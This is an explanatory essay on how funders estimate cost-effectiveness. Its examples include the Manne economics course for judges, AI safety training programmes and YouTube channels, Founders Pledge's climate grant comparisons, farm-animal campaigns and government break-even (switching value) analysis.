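The studies also end too early to capture slow effects. The researchers in Brazil waited up to two years. Baumgartner's team waited four, so its data record the telephone-tax campaign as a failure. Hjort and colleagues note that research may also influence policy by gradually changing how people think, or by persuading donors and citizens first, and that their experiment could not detect either effect. Twenty years after collecting their data, Baumgartner and his co-authors returned to the 98 issues to see whether the winners were still winning, but the abstract of *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* does not give the answer.

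## What have studies measured about building a field?

Field-building often works through the slow effects that these studies miss. A training programme changes some people's careers. Those people may produce research or advice, a government or company may act on it, and the action may help somebody. An estimate for field-building has to include all of these steps, whereas an estimate for an advocacy campaign starts near the end, with a decision by officials.

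Suppose a $1 million fellowship brings ten people into a research field who would otherwise have done something else. A careful evaluator might be able to establish this and report a cost of $100,000 per researcher. If each of the ten has a 1 in 200 chance of making a discovery that leads to a policy worth a million healthy years, the expected gain is 50,000 healthy years, at $20 each. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, each healthy year costs $200. Coefficient Giving's bar is $100, so the funding decision depends on the chance of such a discovery, which nobody can measure.

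Evaluators therefore tend to stop earlier in the chain, at something they can observe:

| Measure | What the evaluator counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | People who finish a course or take a job in the field | Whether they would have entered anyway |
| Careers changed | People who changed direction because of the programme | How good their new work is, and what they would have achieved in their old career |
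| Papers | Publications by former participants | Whether anyone uses them, and unpublished work such as advice to officials |
| Attention | Minutes people spend watching or reading | Whether they remember it or act on it |

### A course for federal judges

The best causal evidence comes from American courts. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) studied the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week economics course that ran from 1976 to 1998. Pro-business foundations and corporations provided much of the funding, and the course paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

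Judges who choose to study economics probably differ from those who don't, so Ash and colleagues left out judges who never took the course. They compared the change in each judge's decisions after the course with the decisions of colleagues who attended in other years. The year a judge attended depended partly on luck, because from 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and accepted them in the order they applied, leaving late applicants to wait for another session. Courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random, so a change in a judge's rulings is unlikely to come from a change in the cases.

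After the course, appeal judges were 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that enforce labour and environmental law. Trial judges were 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The sentences they imposed were about 20% longer, though this result falls just short of statistical significance. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1 to 12 points for prison and about 3 to 29 points for one of the main estimates of votes against agencies.

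The result for agencies is also uncertain because the course may have attracted judges who were already changing their minds. In most versions of the analysis, judges had begun to shift against the agencies in the three years before they attended. This earlier shift disappears in some versions, but Ash and colleagues say they can't fully rule out that the course attracted such judges. Their method also measures only short-run effects, because the judges used for comparison soon take the course themselves.

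They suggest that the course could account for 10% of the rise in conservative rulings between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply a 5-point effect by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. But the 5-point effect has a standard error of 7 points, so the data are also consistent with the course having contributed nothing.

Few programmes could be studied even this well. Judges decide many comparable cases, the courts record every decision, and hundreds of judges took the same course at times they didn't fully control. Researchers, by contrast, choose their own questions and may publish only a few papers a year, and most training programmes pick the applicants they think are best.

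The study measures the course's influence, but a funder also needs to know whether that influence was good. In These Times' *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative* calls the results a "huge return" for the course's backers and regards the change in rulings as harmful to workers. A donor who thinks regulators overreach would count the same change as a benefit. Ash and colleagues say the judgment depends on one's view of the economic approach to law, and they leave open whether the donors got a return on their money.

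### What does a new AI safety researcher cost?

AI safety is research on preventing harm from advanced AI systems. It has many training programmes, and several people have published estimates of what they achieve. One programme, AI Safety Camp, puts people who are interested in the subject into small teams with a mentor for a few weeks. Holton and Yagudin (2024) assessed it for Arb Research, a consultancy, using this calculation:

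cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (participants × share converted)

A participant counts as converted if they became an AI safety researcher and would not have done so without the camp. The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on about 100 participants, and Holton and Yagudin estimated that the camp converts 5% to 10% of them. Their headline result is $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. The lower figure combines the small budget with the low conversion rate, and the higher figure the large budget with the high rate. They also report the other two combinations, which give $6,000 and $60,000.

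To estimate the conversion rate, Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people from three earlier camps. Not counting the camp project itself, 21 had published something on AI or AI safety since the camp and nothing before it. They then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15% for the rate.

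They also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 out of about 249 replied. Seventeen said that they now worked on AI safety or had a side project in it, but only four said that the camp had been pivotal. If nobody who ignored the survey owed a career to the camp, the conversion rate is 4 in 249. The table shows the cost per researcher under each definition:

| Who counts as a new researcher | Share | Cost each, $60,000 budget | Cost each, $300,000 budget |
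|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents now active in AI safety | 71% | $850 | $4,200 |
| Participants who first published after the camp | 21% | $2,900 | $14,000 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 17% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| First published after the camp, with no earlier research experience | 8% | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal, counting everyone who didn't reply as unconverted | 1.6% | $37,000 | $190,000 |

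For the same camps and the same budget, the strictest definition makes a researcher 44 times as expensive as the loosest.

Evaluators usually choose between these definitions by asking participants what they would otherwise have done, but participants can only guess. Some may credit the camp out of gratitude, and others may forget how unsure they were at the time. Eight respondents said the camp nudged them in a direction they were already going. If each nudge brings someone into the field a year early, the eight together add eight years of research, compared with 40 years from four converts who each stay for ten. Leaving out the nudges would then miss about a sixth of the total.

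People with strong opinions are also more likely to answer surveys, as Holton and Yagudin point out. One of the respondents who called the camp pivotal was a co-founder of Arb Research, and in a survey of 24 people, a single reply changes the result by about 4 percentage points. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and both of Arb's directors had attended the camp. Holton and Yagudin disclose these ties, and their 5% to 10% figure relies mainly on the published record.

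Looking up participants' careers avoids relying on their memories, but it doesn't remove selection bias. Suppose a programme accepts 50 of its 500 applicants and 25 of them enter the field, 20 of whom would have entered anyway. The programme has added five people to the field. An evaluator who counts entrants would credit it with 25, and one who compares them with the rejected applicants, 10% of whom enter the field, would credit it with 20, because the programme chose the applicants who were already most likely to enter.

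A programme could solve this by drawing lots among applicants it considers equally promising, but it would need many such applicants. If a camp raises the share of people who become researchers from 20% to 28%, a trial would need about 440 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A camp that takes 100 people a year would need more than four years to fill the group that attends, and several more to see what the participants did next.

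Training is also only the first cost. Holton and Yagudin used records from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for this kind of work, to calculate that supporting an AI safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. A funder who pays a new researcher for ten years will spend $800,000, so it matters little whether the training cost $12,000 or $30,000. If a university or company pays the salary instead, the funder gets the research for the price of the training. Holton and Yagudin guessed that new researchers were worth more to the field than extra money for established ones, but noted that this would be wrong if the field was short of money rather than people. They did not try to measure the quality of the research.

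### Turning careers into research years

Two models built for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, do try to include quality. Their unit is the quality-adjusted research year. In outline, the calculation is:

benefit = (research years with the programme − research years without it) × quality weight

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize competition for detecting trojans (hidden behaviours planted in an AI model), as well as a workshop and a social event at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The results, in quality-adjusted research years per $1 million, were 390 for the competition, 3,300 for the workshop and 29,000 for the social event.

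At the last rate, a $5,000 social event would produce the equivalent of 145 years of research. Very cheap events can score this highly because the result is so sensitive to a few assumed conversions. A $5,000 evening scores 2,000 per $1 million, five times as much as the competition, if it leads one person to do ten years of standard-quality research, and zero if nobody changes course. A survey of the guests could hardly settle which happened, since few people can say whether one evening changed their career.

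The companion model, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), covers a fellowship, an undergraduate course, a university student group and research stipends. Both models are meant to support decisions without determining them, and a programme with a low score may still be worth funding.

The quality weights are harder to check than the number of participants. The comments on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* include two explanations for treating a scientist as ten times as productive as a PhD student: that few students become scientists, and that the average scientist has probably collected more than ten times as many citations. A reader replied that every ability setting in the published code was equal to one, and asked where the ten came from. If the right weight is three rather than ten, the estimated benefit of a programme for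 scientists falls by 70% relative to that of a programme for students. Citations are a doubtful guide to the right weight, because older researchers have had longer to collect them.

Holton later converted the camp's result into the same unit. If each researcher costs $30,000 and does ten years of quality-adjusted work, $1 million produces 333 research years, which Holton thought was similar to the Center's estimate for its undergraduate course. The agreement is weak support for either figure because Holton had assumed the ten years. The result would be 833 at $12,000 per researcher with the same ten years, and 50 at $60,000 per researcher with three years of work. Holton noted that the answer depends heavily on how soon very powerful AI arrives.

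### Minutes of attention

The most detailed recent estimate measures attention. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, compared YouTube channels and podcasts about AI safety using this formula:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

They then divided by cost, including the value of unpaid time. View counts and video lengths come from YouTube. Some creators supplied their own viewing data, and for the others Abramovitch assumed the average viewer watches a third of a video.

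The evaluator chooses the last three factors, which are weights. The audience weight is 1 for an average person and higher for people with more influence, and is normally between 0.1 and 100. Fidelity, normally between 0.01 and 10, is how well the video conveys an important message compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has made AI safety videos for about ten years. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. The audience and fidelity weights alone could make the scores of two videos with identical viewing figures differ by a factor of a million.

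Good channels scored about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen calculated that YouTube advertising buys about 8 minutes per dollar, and that paying people the average world income to watch would buy 10, but neither figure is adjusted for quality. Before any weighting, Miles's channel had an estimated 31.6 million viewer minutes at a cost of about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar, which is four times the advertising figure. Applying the audience weight of 12 that Abramovitch gave Miles raises this to about 380, or 47 times the advertising figure. A fair comparison would weight the advertisement's audience too, since advertisers can choose whom they reach.

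Abramovitch based the high weight on conversations with about 50 people, most of whom he met at a San Francisco venue and a social event. When he asked which AI safety creators they watched, Miles was the first name that came up. Three people said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. The channel cost about $330,000 per researcher if they were the only three, or $20,000 if there were 50 in all. The lower figure is within the range that Holton and Yagudin gave for the camp. A survey of how people came to the field would help narrow the estimate, but it would also rely on self-reports.

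A dispute in the comments shows how much the choices matter. A creator whose short clips had scored 18 replied that the right figure was 389. Part of the difference arose because the estimate of viewing time was about a tenth of the true figure. The creator also counted four weeks of grant money ($8,000) as the cost, while Abramovitch wanted to count all 13 weeks of work at the same rate ($26,000). With the corrected viewing time and the higher cost, the clips had 160 unweighted minutes per dollar.

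They still disagreed about the clips' quality. Abramovitch had given the clips an overall weight of 0.1. The creator first proposed 2, then halved it to 1 after another reader objected. The score is 16 with Abramovitch's weight and 160 with the creator's, and better viewing data can't show which weight is right.

The treatment of revenue can matter as much. Abramovitch and Chen subtract a channel's income from its costs, so a podcast that cost $750,000 and earned $500,000 counts as costing $250,000. If its income rose to $700,000, its score would be five times as high with no extra viewers. As a podcast approaches breaking even, its score approaches infinity. For a podcast that needs no donations, the useful question is whether a grant would bring it more viewers.

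Evaluators can also have a stake in the answer. Chen and Abramovitch published a version of their estimate, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, on the site of the funding platform Manifund. In it, Chen discloses that some of Manifund's most popular projects have been AI safety videos and that the platform may do more of them.

### What has changed in 2026?

AI safety has much more money now than when most of these estimates appeared. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to the field, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. The careers charity 80,000 Hours guesses in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that all philanthropy for the field up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion, and thinks that future giving could reach that amount every year. Both argue that the field needs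 more grantmakers.

If money is growing faster than the number of people who can use it well, an extra researcher or grantmaker is worth more than in 2024, and a funder can accept a higher cost for training one. The evidence on how many people join a field because of a programme has not grown in the same way. Hazell credits funders such as Coefficient Giving with a strong record of starting organisations and careers that would not otherwise have existed. Hazell is a grantmaker assessing grantmakers' work, so this claim needs the same caution as a participant's assessment of a camp they attended.

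Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) sorts the projects at four training programmes, including AI Safety Camp, by research theme. This can help a funder find neglected topics, but it can't show what the participants go on to do or what they would have done without a place.

Cost-per-researcher figures also depend on the assumption that somebody will keep paying the researchers. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspects that several of the field's main funders hold much of their wealth in AI. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that money for AI safety might be worth much less after a crash anyway.

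A 10% risk of a crash has little effect on the estimate for any one programme. If a crash cut a 10-year research career to 2 years, the expected career would fall from 10 years to 9.2. But a crash would affect every training programme at once, so a funder could not reduce the risk by spreading its grants among them.

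## Is it easier to compare options within one cause area?

Comparing options within one cause area, such as climate change or farm animal welfare, is often easier because the options tend to share a unit, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, and many of the same unknowns. A risk that lowers the value of every option in the same proportion doesn't change which option is best. For example, if a crash at the leading AI companies shortened every new researcher's career by the same proportion, a programme that trains researchers for $12,000 each would still produce 2.5 times as many research years per training dollar as one that needs $30,000.

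### How shared unknowns cancel

Take two climate campaigns, A and B, whose values are:

A = S × a

B = S × b

S stands for everything that affects both campaigns equally, such as how often advocacy changes policy and how far a new policy cuts emissions. The factors a and b stand for what is specific to each campaign, such as the skill of its staff. Suppose that all the errors are independent, and that the 90% interval for S covers a 1,000-fold range, or a factor of about 32 either way, while a and b are each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way.

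The value of each campaign is then uncertain by a factor of about 34 either way. But S drops out when one value is divided by the other:

A ÷ B = (S × a) ÷ (S × b) = a ÷ b

The variances of log a and log b add, so the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7, in either direction. If the best guess is that A is three times as good as B, there is a 97% chance that A is better.

An analyst who estimated the two campaigns separately, and forgot that both estimates contain the same S, would put the uncertainty in the ratio at a factor of about 146 either way. They would put the chance that A is better at only 64%.

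Ozzie Gooen's *Relative Value Functions* (2023) gives a simpler example. Giving $1 to an average person might be worth anything from 0.001 to 100 minutes of healthy life, and giving $5 might be worth 0.005 to 500. Both ranges are wide because nobody knows how to convert dollars into health, but $5 is still worth about five times as much as $1. Treating the ranges as unrelated would wrongly imply that $5 could be worth anywhere from 0.0015 to 17,000 times as much as $1, with about a one-in-three chance that $1 was worth more.

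*A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* (Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh, 2021) applies the same reasoning to climate grants. They say that a project they fund might avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide for $0.001 or for $10, a 10,000-fold range, but that a donor only needs to know whether it is better than the alternatives. In their analogy, most people don't know their own risk of dying on a motorcycle or in a car, but they can still be confident that the motorcycle is more dangerous.

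Shared inputs cancel out when a funder compares two grants, but they still affect whether either grant meets the funder's bar. Coefficient Giving's default speed-up of five years is one such input. If the right figure were three years, two grants with estimated returns of 2,000 and 1,500 would have returns of 1,200 and 900. The first would still be better, but the second would fall below the funder's bar of 1,000.

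### Founders Pledge's multipliers

Founders Pledge chooses its climate grants by comparing options with one another. These grants came to about $38.8 million in 2025 (Founders Pledge, *Meeting the Moment*, 2025). In a 2023 account of its method, it argued that an estimate for one organisation in isolation is "fundamentally insufficient for claims of high impact".

In many fields of climate philanthropy, Founders Pledge's first response to a claim of "highest impact" is that the claim is probably a false positive. One reason is that analysts can choose from many models and inputs. For example, plausible inputs for the lead-paint scanner gave returns from 670 to 270,000, so a high estimate for one grant is weak evidence that it is better than others. The other reason is that climate philanthropy is crowded, so a grant may add little to what other funders, campaigners and policies would have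 achieved anyway. Founders Pledge thinks studying how well an intervention works is less than half of the work.

This argument is convincing for claims that something is the best option, since nobody can know that without looking at the other options. But an isolated estimate that stays above the bar even with pessimistic inputs is still a reason to make the grant.

Founders Pledge describes every option with the same attributes and estimates how much each attribute multiplies the expected impact. Ackva and colleagues demonstrate this with two fictional organisations. One campaigns in Europe for direct air capture, which uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The other supports superhot rock geothermal power in the United States, which would draw energy from very hot rock deep underground.

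| Attribute | Air capture, Europe | Geothermal, United States | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses advocacy | Yes | Yes | None: the same multiplier of 5 to 20 applies to both |
| Theory of change | Innovation | Innovation | None |
| Cost-effectiveness of supporting the technology | Lower | Higher | Geothermal is better in over 90% of simulations |
| Region's capacity for innovation | High | High, but less certain | Small |
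| Usefulness if other climate efforts fail | 20th to 40th percentile | 60th to 80th percentile | Favours geothermal |
| Strength of the organisation | Similar | Similar | Small |
| Chance that the funding is additional | Slightly lower | Slightly higher, but less certain | Slightly favours geothermal |

Multiplying the attributes gives an average score of 3.7 for the air-capture group and 123 for the geothermal group, which scores higher in 91% of simulations. Ackva and colleagues present this as many pieces of weak evidence adding up to a fairly confident conclusion. However, the technology comparison alone favoured geothermal in over 90% of simulations, so the other attributes seem to have added little confidence to the ranking. The 33-fold gap between the averages is less reliable than the ranking, because the geothermal average depends heavily on rare, very large successes.

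### Unknowns that move together

Some unknowns are related without being identical. Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh illustrate this with invented probabilities for two questions about the future:

| | 3 degrees of warming | 6 degrees of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream clean technologies succeed | 40% | 10% |
| Mainstream clean technologies fail | 10% | 40% |

Each outcome has a 50% chance overall, but failure and severe warming usually occur together. Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions is worth 1 unit in the milder future and 4 units in the hotter one, where each extra degree does more damage. A backup technology that avoids a tonne only if mainstream technologies fail has an expected value of 10% × 1 + 40% × 4, or 1.7 units. A technology that avoids a tonne only if mainstream technologies succeed has an expected value of 40% × 1 + 10% × 4, or 0.8 units. An analyst who treated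 mainstream failure and severe warming as independent would give each of the four combinations a 25% chance and value both technologies at 1.25 units.

Founders Pledge's model handles both kinds of relationship by simulating thousands of possible states of the world. In each state it draws one value for the effect of advocacy, for example, and applies that value to every option that uses advocacy. It then calculates the value of every combination of grants that fits the budget and ranks the combinations by their average value across the states. The number of combinations grows quickly, from at most eight with three possible grants to about a million with twenty.

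In a published example, allocation 475 had the highest average and allocation 467 came second, but their intervals overlapped. Founders Pledge would choose 475 if it had to decide at once. Given more time, it would first study the unknowns that could change the order. By contrast, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, said it simulated full distributions only in rare cases. In *Grantmaking methodology for high-uncertainty contexts* (2026), Founders Pledge says it now aims to release its tool to organisations working on other causes.

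### Counting chickens

Coefficient Giving has published an estimate for a farm animal group that it calls Feather Forward. The group campaigns for companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens and to improve the treatment of chickens raised for meat. The estimate measures impact by the number of animals alive at any one time whose conditions improve.

Feather Forward spent $1 million over two years. Staff estimated that its work affected 34 million animals through 13 national cage-free commitments, six national commitments on meat chickens, two global cage-free commitments it contributed to, and companies' progress on earlier promises.

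Staff gave the group 80% of the credit for the national wins, because one other organisation in the country had helped. They gave it 10% of the credit for the global wins, because it ran almost all the campaigns in its part of the world, where about 10% of the wins occurred. Staff then applied a further adjustment, usually of 40% to 60%, because a company's promise helps no animals until somebody makes sure the company keeps it. This left 5.4 million animals, or 5.4 per dollar spent.

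Coefficient Giving doesn't say how many animals each kind of win covered. If every animal counted at 80% for national wins and 10% for global ones, and the last adjustment was 50% throughout, the national wins would have covered about 11 million animals and the global wins about 23 million. The national wins would then account for a third of the animals but almost four-fifths of the credited total.

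To put a full value on helping 5.4 million animals, staff also estimate how many years earlier the reforms happened, how much better each animal's life became and how much a chicken can suffer. Estimates of how much a chicken can suffer are extremely uncertain, but this factor cancels out when the funder compares two groups that help chickens. If another group spent $1 million on similar campaigns and earned credit for 2.7 million animals, Feather Forward would be twice as cost-effective however much a chicken can suffer. The improvement per animal cancels out only if both groups win the same reforms, because a hen leaving a cage and a meat chicken getting more space don't benefit equally.

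Credit shares may not cancel out either. One group might win national commitments covering 10 million hens and get 80% of the credit, while another helps to win global commitments covering 60 million and gets 10%. The first would be credited with 8 million hens and the second with 6 million. If the second group really deserved 15%, it would be credited with 9 million, more than the first.

### Asking people for ratios

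When there is no unit for comparing options, a funder can ask people how many times better one option is than another. Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tried this with six researchers from the effective-altruism movement. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 pieces of writing, which ranged from a forum comment to *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon's founding work on information theory.

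In an app, people saw two items at a time and estimated how valuable the first was compared with the second. The app sorted the items as they went, so they didn't have to compare all 105 possible pairs and couldn't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. One paper was the reference, with a value of 1. To calculate every other item's value, the app multiplied the ratios along each chain of comparisons linking it to the reference, then took the geometric mean of the results. For example, if three chains gave 60, 20 and 25, the item's value was (60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3), or about 31.

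The six researchers ranked the items in fairly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one item was than another. The best item was about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst in Fin Moorhouse's estimates (5.1 orders of magnitude) and about 4 trillion times as valuable in Gavin Leech's (12.6 orders of magnitude). A ranking is enough to choose between two projects that cost the same, but if one costs ten times as much as the other, the funder needs to know whether it is more than ten times as valuable.

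Each researcher's own estimates were also inconsistent. One chain of Misha Yagudin's comparisons implied that one item was 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin put the ratio at 33 when comparing the two directly. Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but the ratio for one pair was 10 by one chain of comparisons and 50,000 by another.

Some of this may reflect confusion about the question, because participants weren't sure whether "value" meant counterfactual impact, a Shapley value or the total. They also spent only a few minutes on each item. One reader defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a short encyclopedia entry and a well-known book, arguing that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, dealt with an issue 1,000 times as important and made 1,000 times as many new points. This multiplies three rough guesses, and asking for a ratio doesn't remove the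 uncertainty in each of them.

In a follow-up later in 2022, six researchers used two methods to compare nine grants for AI safety. The ranges a researcher gave for the same grant often didn't overlap. After an hour's discussion, the researchers' estimates mostly agreed. They may have learned from one another or deferred to the most confident speakers. They had also all received the same briefing, which included its writer's opinions of the grants.

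Gooen still favours storing estimates as ratios, even if quick surveys are a poor way to produce them. Gooen proposes writing a computer function that returns the ratio, with its uncertainty, for any two items on a list. People who disagree about whether climate change matters more than nuclear war may still agree about which of two climate projects is better, and the function would preserve that agreement. It would need programmers to build it and readers who understood its output.

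### When options work in different ways

The 97% confidence in the first example depended on both campaigns having exactly the same S. The table shows how that confidence changes when they share only part of it. Everything else stays the same, including the best guess that A is three times as good as B. The first column is the share of the variance of log S that the two campaigns have in common.

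| Share of the uncertainty in S that is common | Uncertainty in the ratio, either way | Chance that A is really better |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Factor of 2.7 | 97% |
| 90% | Factor of 6 | 84% |
| 50% | Factor of 36 | 69% |
| 0% | Factor of 146 | 64% |

Comparing options within one cause area loses most of its advantage once half of the uncertainty is specific to each option. Two campaigns for clean-energy research in similar countries might be near the top of the table. A research campaign and a lawsuit against a coal plant would be much further down, although both aim to reduce emissions.

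Founders Pledge's model shows the same effect. One example compares allocation 330, which includes a grant for "paradigm shaping" (introducing new ideas that might influence policy in the long run), with allocation 475, which does not. Uncertainty about paradigm shaping mattered about ten times as much to the comparison as uncertainty about particular technologies. Likewise, the multiplier for advocacy cancels out when comparing two advocacy groups, but not when comparing an advocacy group with one that plants trees. In another Founders Pledge example, advocacy multiplies impact by either 0.5 or 10, with equal probability. The average is 5.25, so advocacy looks much better than direct work, but there is a 50% chance that it is only half as good.

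Some animal advocates argue that projects within one cause area can lack even a common unit for comparison. *Animal advocates should be cautious of cost-effectiveness*, an article by Dilan, considers four projects that all aim to end industrial animal farming: lobbying a government to remove barriers to alternative proteins, campaigning for universities to serve plant-based food by default, building a network of grassroots activists, and taking a large company to court. Dilan thinks comparing their cost-effectiveness is extremely hard and perhaps impossible, because they produce different things, such as legal changes and activists. Funders who try anyway may favour whatever is quickest and easiest to measure.

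Dilan accepts comparisons when projects share a strategy, such as five that all try to raise the market share of alternative proteins in Europe, or when the gap between two approaches is so large that the units hardly matter. Otherwise, Dilan suggests asking whether a project produces a change the movement needs, whether others are already doing enough to bring it about, whether the project is likely to succeed, and whether it is efficient compared with projects that have the same aim.

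Several readers replied that a common unit does exist. One pointed to the suffering-adjusted day, which equals one day of disabling pain for a human and can count suffering prevented far in the future. Another said that Dilan's questions should also be turned into numbers, because leaving out a hard-to-measure effect amounts to estimating it at zero. Evaluators have applied a common unit to quite different work. In an estimate for five programmes in Poland, including campaigns for cage-free eggs, efforts to block new factory farms and a campaign to ban fur farming, the animal-years affected per dollar were all within a factor of ten of one another.

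The readers are right that advocates can express lobbying, lawsuits and activism in one unit, but the estimates still depend on different unknowns. How often courts rule against farming companies has little bearing on how many activists will still be active in ten years, so the errors in the two estimates won't cancel. Dilan's objection therefore applies most strongly to the grassroots network, whose effects on animals are many steps away, and least to the Polish programmes, most of which aim at specific changes to how farmers keep animals.

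### Comparing one cause with another

Comparisons across causes need moral weights, which are judgments about how much different kinds of benefit matter. Coefficient Giving's farm animal team uses different moral weights and a different funding bar from the rest of its global health and wellbeing staff. The Feather Forward grant easily cleared the team's bar, but this doesn't show it was better than a malaria grant.

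Comparing the two requires deciding how much a year of better conditions for a chicken is worth. Suppose Feather Forward's campaigns brought the reforms forward by five years, giving chickens 27 million animal-years of better conditions. At Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 per healthy human year, $1 million has to buy 10,000 healthy years. The grant meets that bar if each chicken's year of better conditions is worth 1/2,700 of a healthy human year, or about three hours. A donor who thinks it is worth a day would rate the grant at about seven times the bar, while one who thinks it is worth ten minutes would rate it at about a twentieth of the bar. More evidence about companies' promises would not settle that disagreement.

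The choice of cause can also matter more than the choice within it. Founders Pledge estimates that helping the world's poorest people does at least 100 times as much good as helping poor people in a rich country, and that the Against Malaria Foundation does about ten times as much good as giving cash to the very poor. On those figures, a donor who found a homelessness charity in San Francisco ten times as good as others there would still do at most a tenth as much good as one who gave cash to very poor people abroad. Founders Pledge's climate team takes a donor's interest in climate as given and looks for the best grants within it, without asking whether another cause would do more good.

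The ratio between two projects' effects also doesn't show whether those effects are good or harmful. Gooen imagines two analysts who agree that one project to develop meat without animals has twice the effect of another. One of them thinks such projects cause net harm because of their effects on insects, so would consider the higher-ranked project the worse one to fund.

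## Which rougher calculations can replace a full estimate?

Funders can make many decisions without a full estimate. For example, they only need to know whether a grant is cost-effective enough to fund, or which fields to look at first when choosing a new one. Four rougher calculations can help with such decisions, and each avoids at least one of the inputs that are hardest to estimate.

### The break-even probability

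A campaign's chance of success is often the input with the least evidence behind it. Instead of guessing it, a funder can calculate how high it would have to be. The break-even probability is the smallest added chance of success at which a grant would be worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost × bar ÷ value if successful

Suppose a campaign costs $2 million and the bar is 2,000, as Coefficient Giving's was until July 2026. The campaign needs an expected benefit of 4 billion Coefficient Giving dollars. If the reform would save 200,000 healthy years annually and the campaign would bring it forward by five years, success is worth 1 million healthy years, or 100 billion Coefficient Giving dollars. The campaign therefore meets the bar if it raises the chance of success by 4 percentage points. If the reform would save only 10,000 healthy years annually, success is worth 5 billion, and the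 campaign has to raise the chance by 80 points.

| Healthy years saved annually | Value if successful, in Coefficient Giving dollars | Points needed at the old bar of 2,000 | Points needed at the present bar of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 100 billion | 4 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 25 billion | 16 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 5 billion | 80 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 2.5 billion | Impossible | 80 |

Most of the measured attempts to influence policy added between 0 and about 10 points. A funder could reasonably accept a campaign that needs 2 points and reject one that needs 80. If a campaign needs 8 or 16, the funder has to look more closely at the campaign itself.

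The Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, once considered spending $30 million over eight years to reduce corruption in Nigeria, through work such as monitoring government budgets. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, staff thought that success would double the incomes of about 8 million very poor people for ten years. They estimated a 25% chance of success and gave the foundation 10% of the credit. Doubling one person's income for a year is worth about 35,000 Coefficient Giving dollars, so the foundation's share of a success would be worth about 280 billion of those dollars. Coefficient Giving's current bar requires a $30 million grant to produce 30 billion of them. The grant would therefore meet the bar if its chance of success were at least about 11%, which is less than half of the staff's 25% estimate.

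That apparently comfortable margin depends on the other inputs. The foundation expected to contribute less than 5% of the total effort but assigned itself 10% of the credit because it thought its leadership would have a wider influence. With a credit share of 5%, the break-even probability is about 22%. The assumed benefit is even more doubtful. If success raised those 8 million incomes by 10% instead of doubling them, the grants would need a 79% chance of success to break even.

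A funder can do the same calculation for any input that multiplies the result. With the other inputs at their best guesses, the lead-paint scanner stays above the current bar unless its chance of becoming a reference method is below 7.5% or its speed-up is below 1.2 years.

### How governments use break-even analysis

British civil servants call the result a switching value, the value of an input at which a proposal stops being worth its cost. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), they should calculate switching values for at least their preferred option. If a benefit has no price, they can work out what it would need to be worth for the proposal to break even, then explain whether past evidence makes that value likely. HM Treasury has withdrawn the editions published before February 2026.

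HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) includes an imaginary project with an initial investment of £2 million. Over five years its benefits are worth £3.54 million in today's money, and its other costs come to £958,000. The difference, £2.582 million, is the switching value of the investment, which means the investment could cost 29% more before the project stopped being worthwhile.

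Circular A-4, the guidance American agencies follow when analysing regulations, calls for a "threshold", or break-even, analysis when effects that an agency can't quantify are likely to be important. The Biden administration updated the circular in November 2023, but President Trump rescinded the update in January 2025 (*Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration*, The Regulatory Review, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget reinstated the original 2003 version the following month, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

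Even with the guidance in force, benefits may not affect the decision. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) points out that an executive order from Trump's first term set requirements for new regulations regardless of their benefits. Under a rule like that, whether a regulation breaks even makes no difference.

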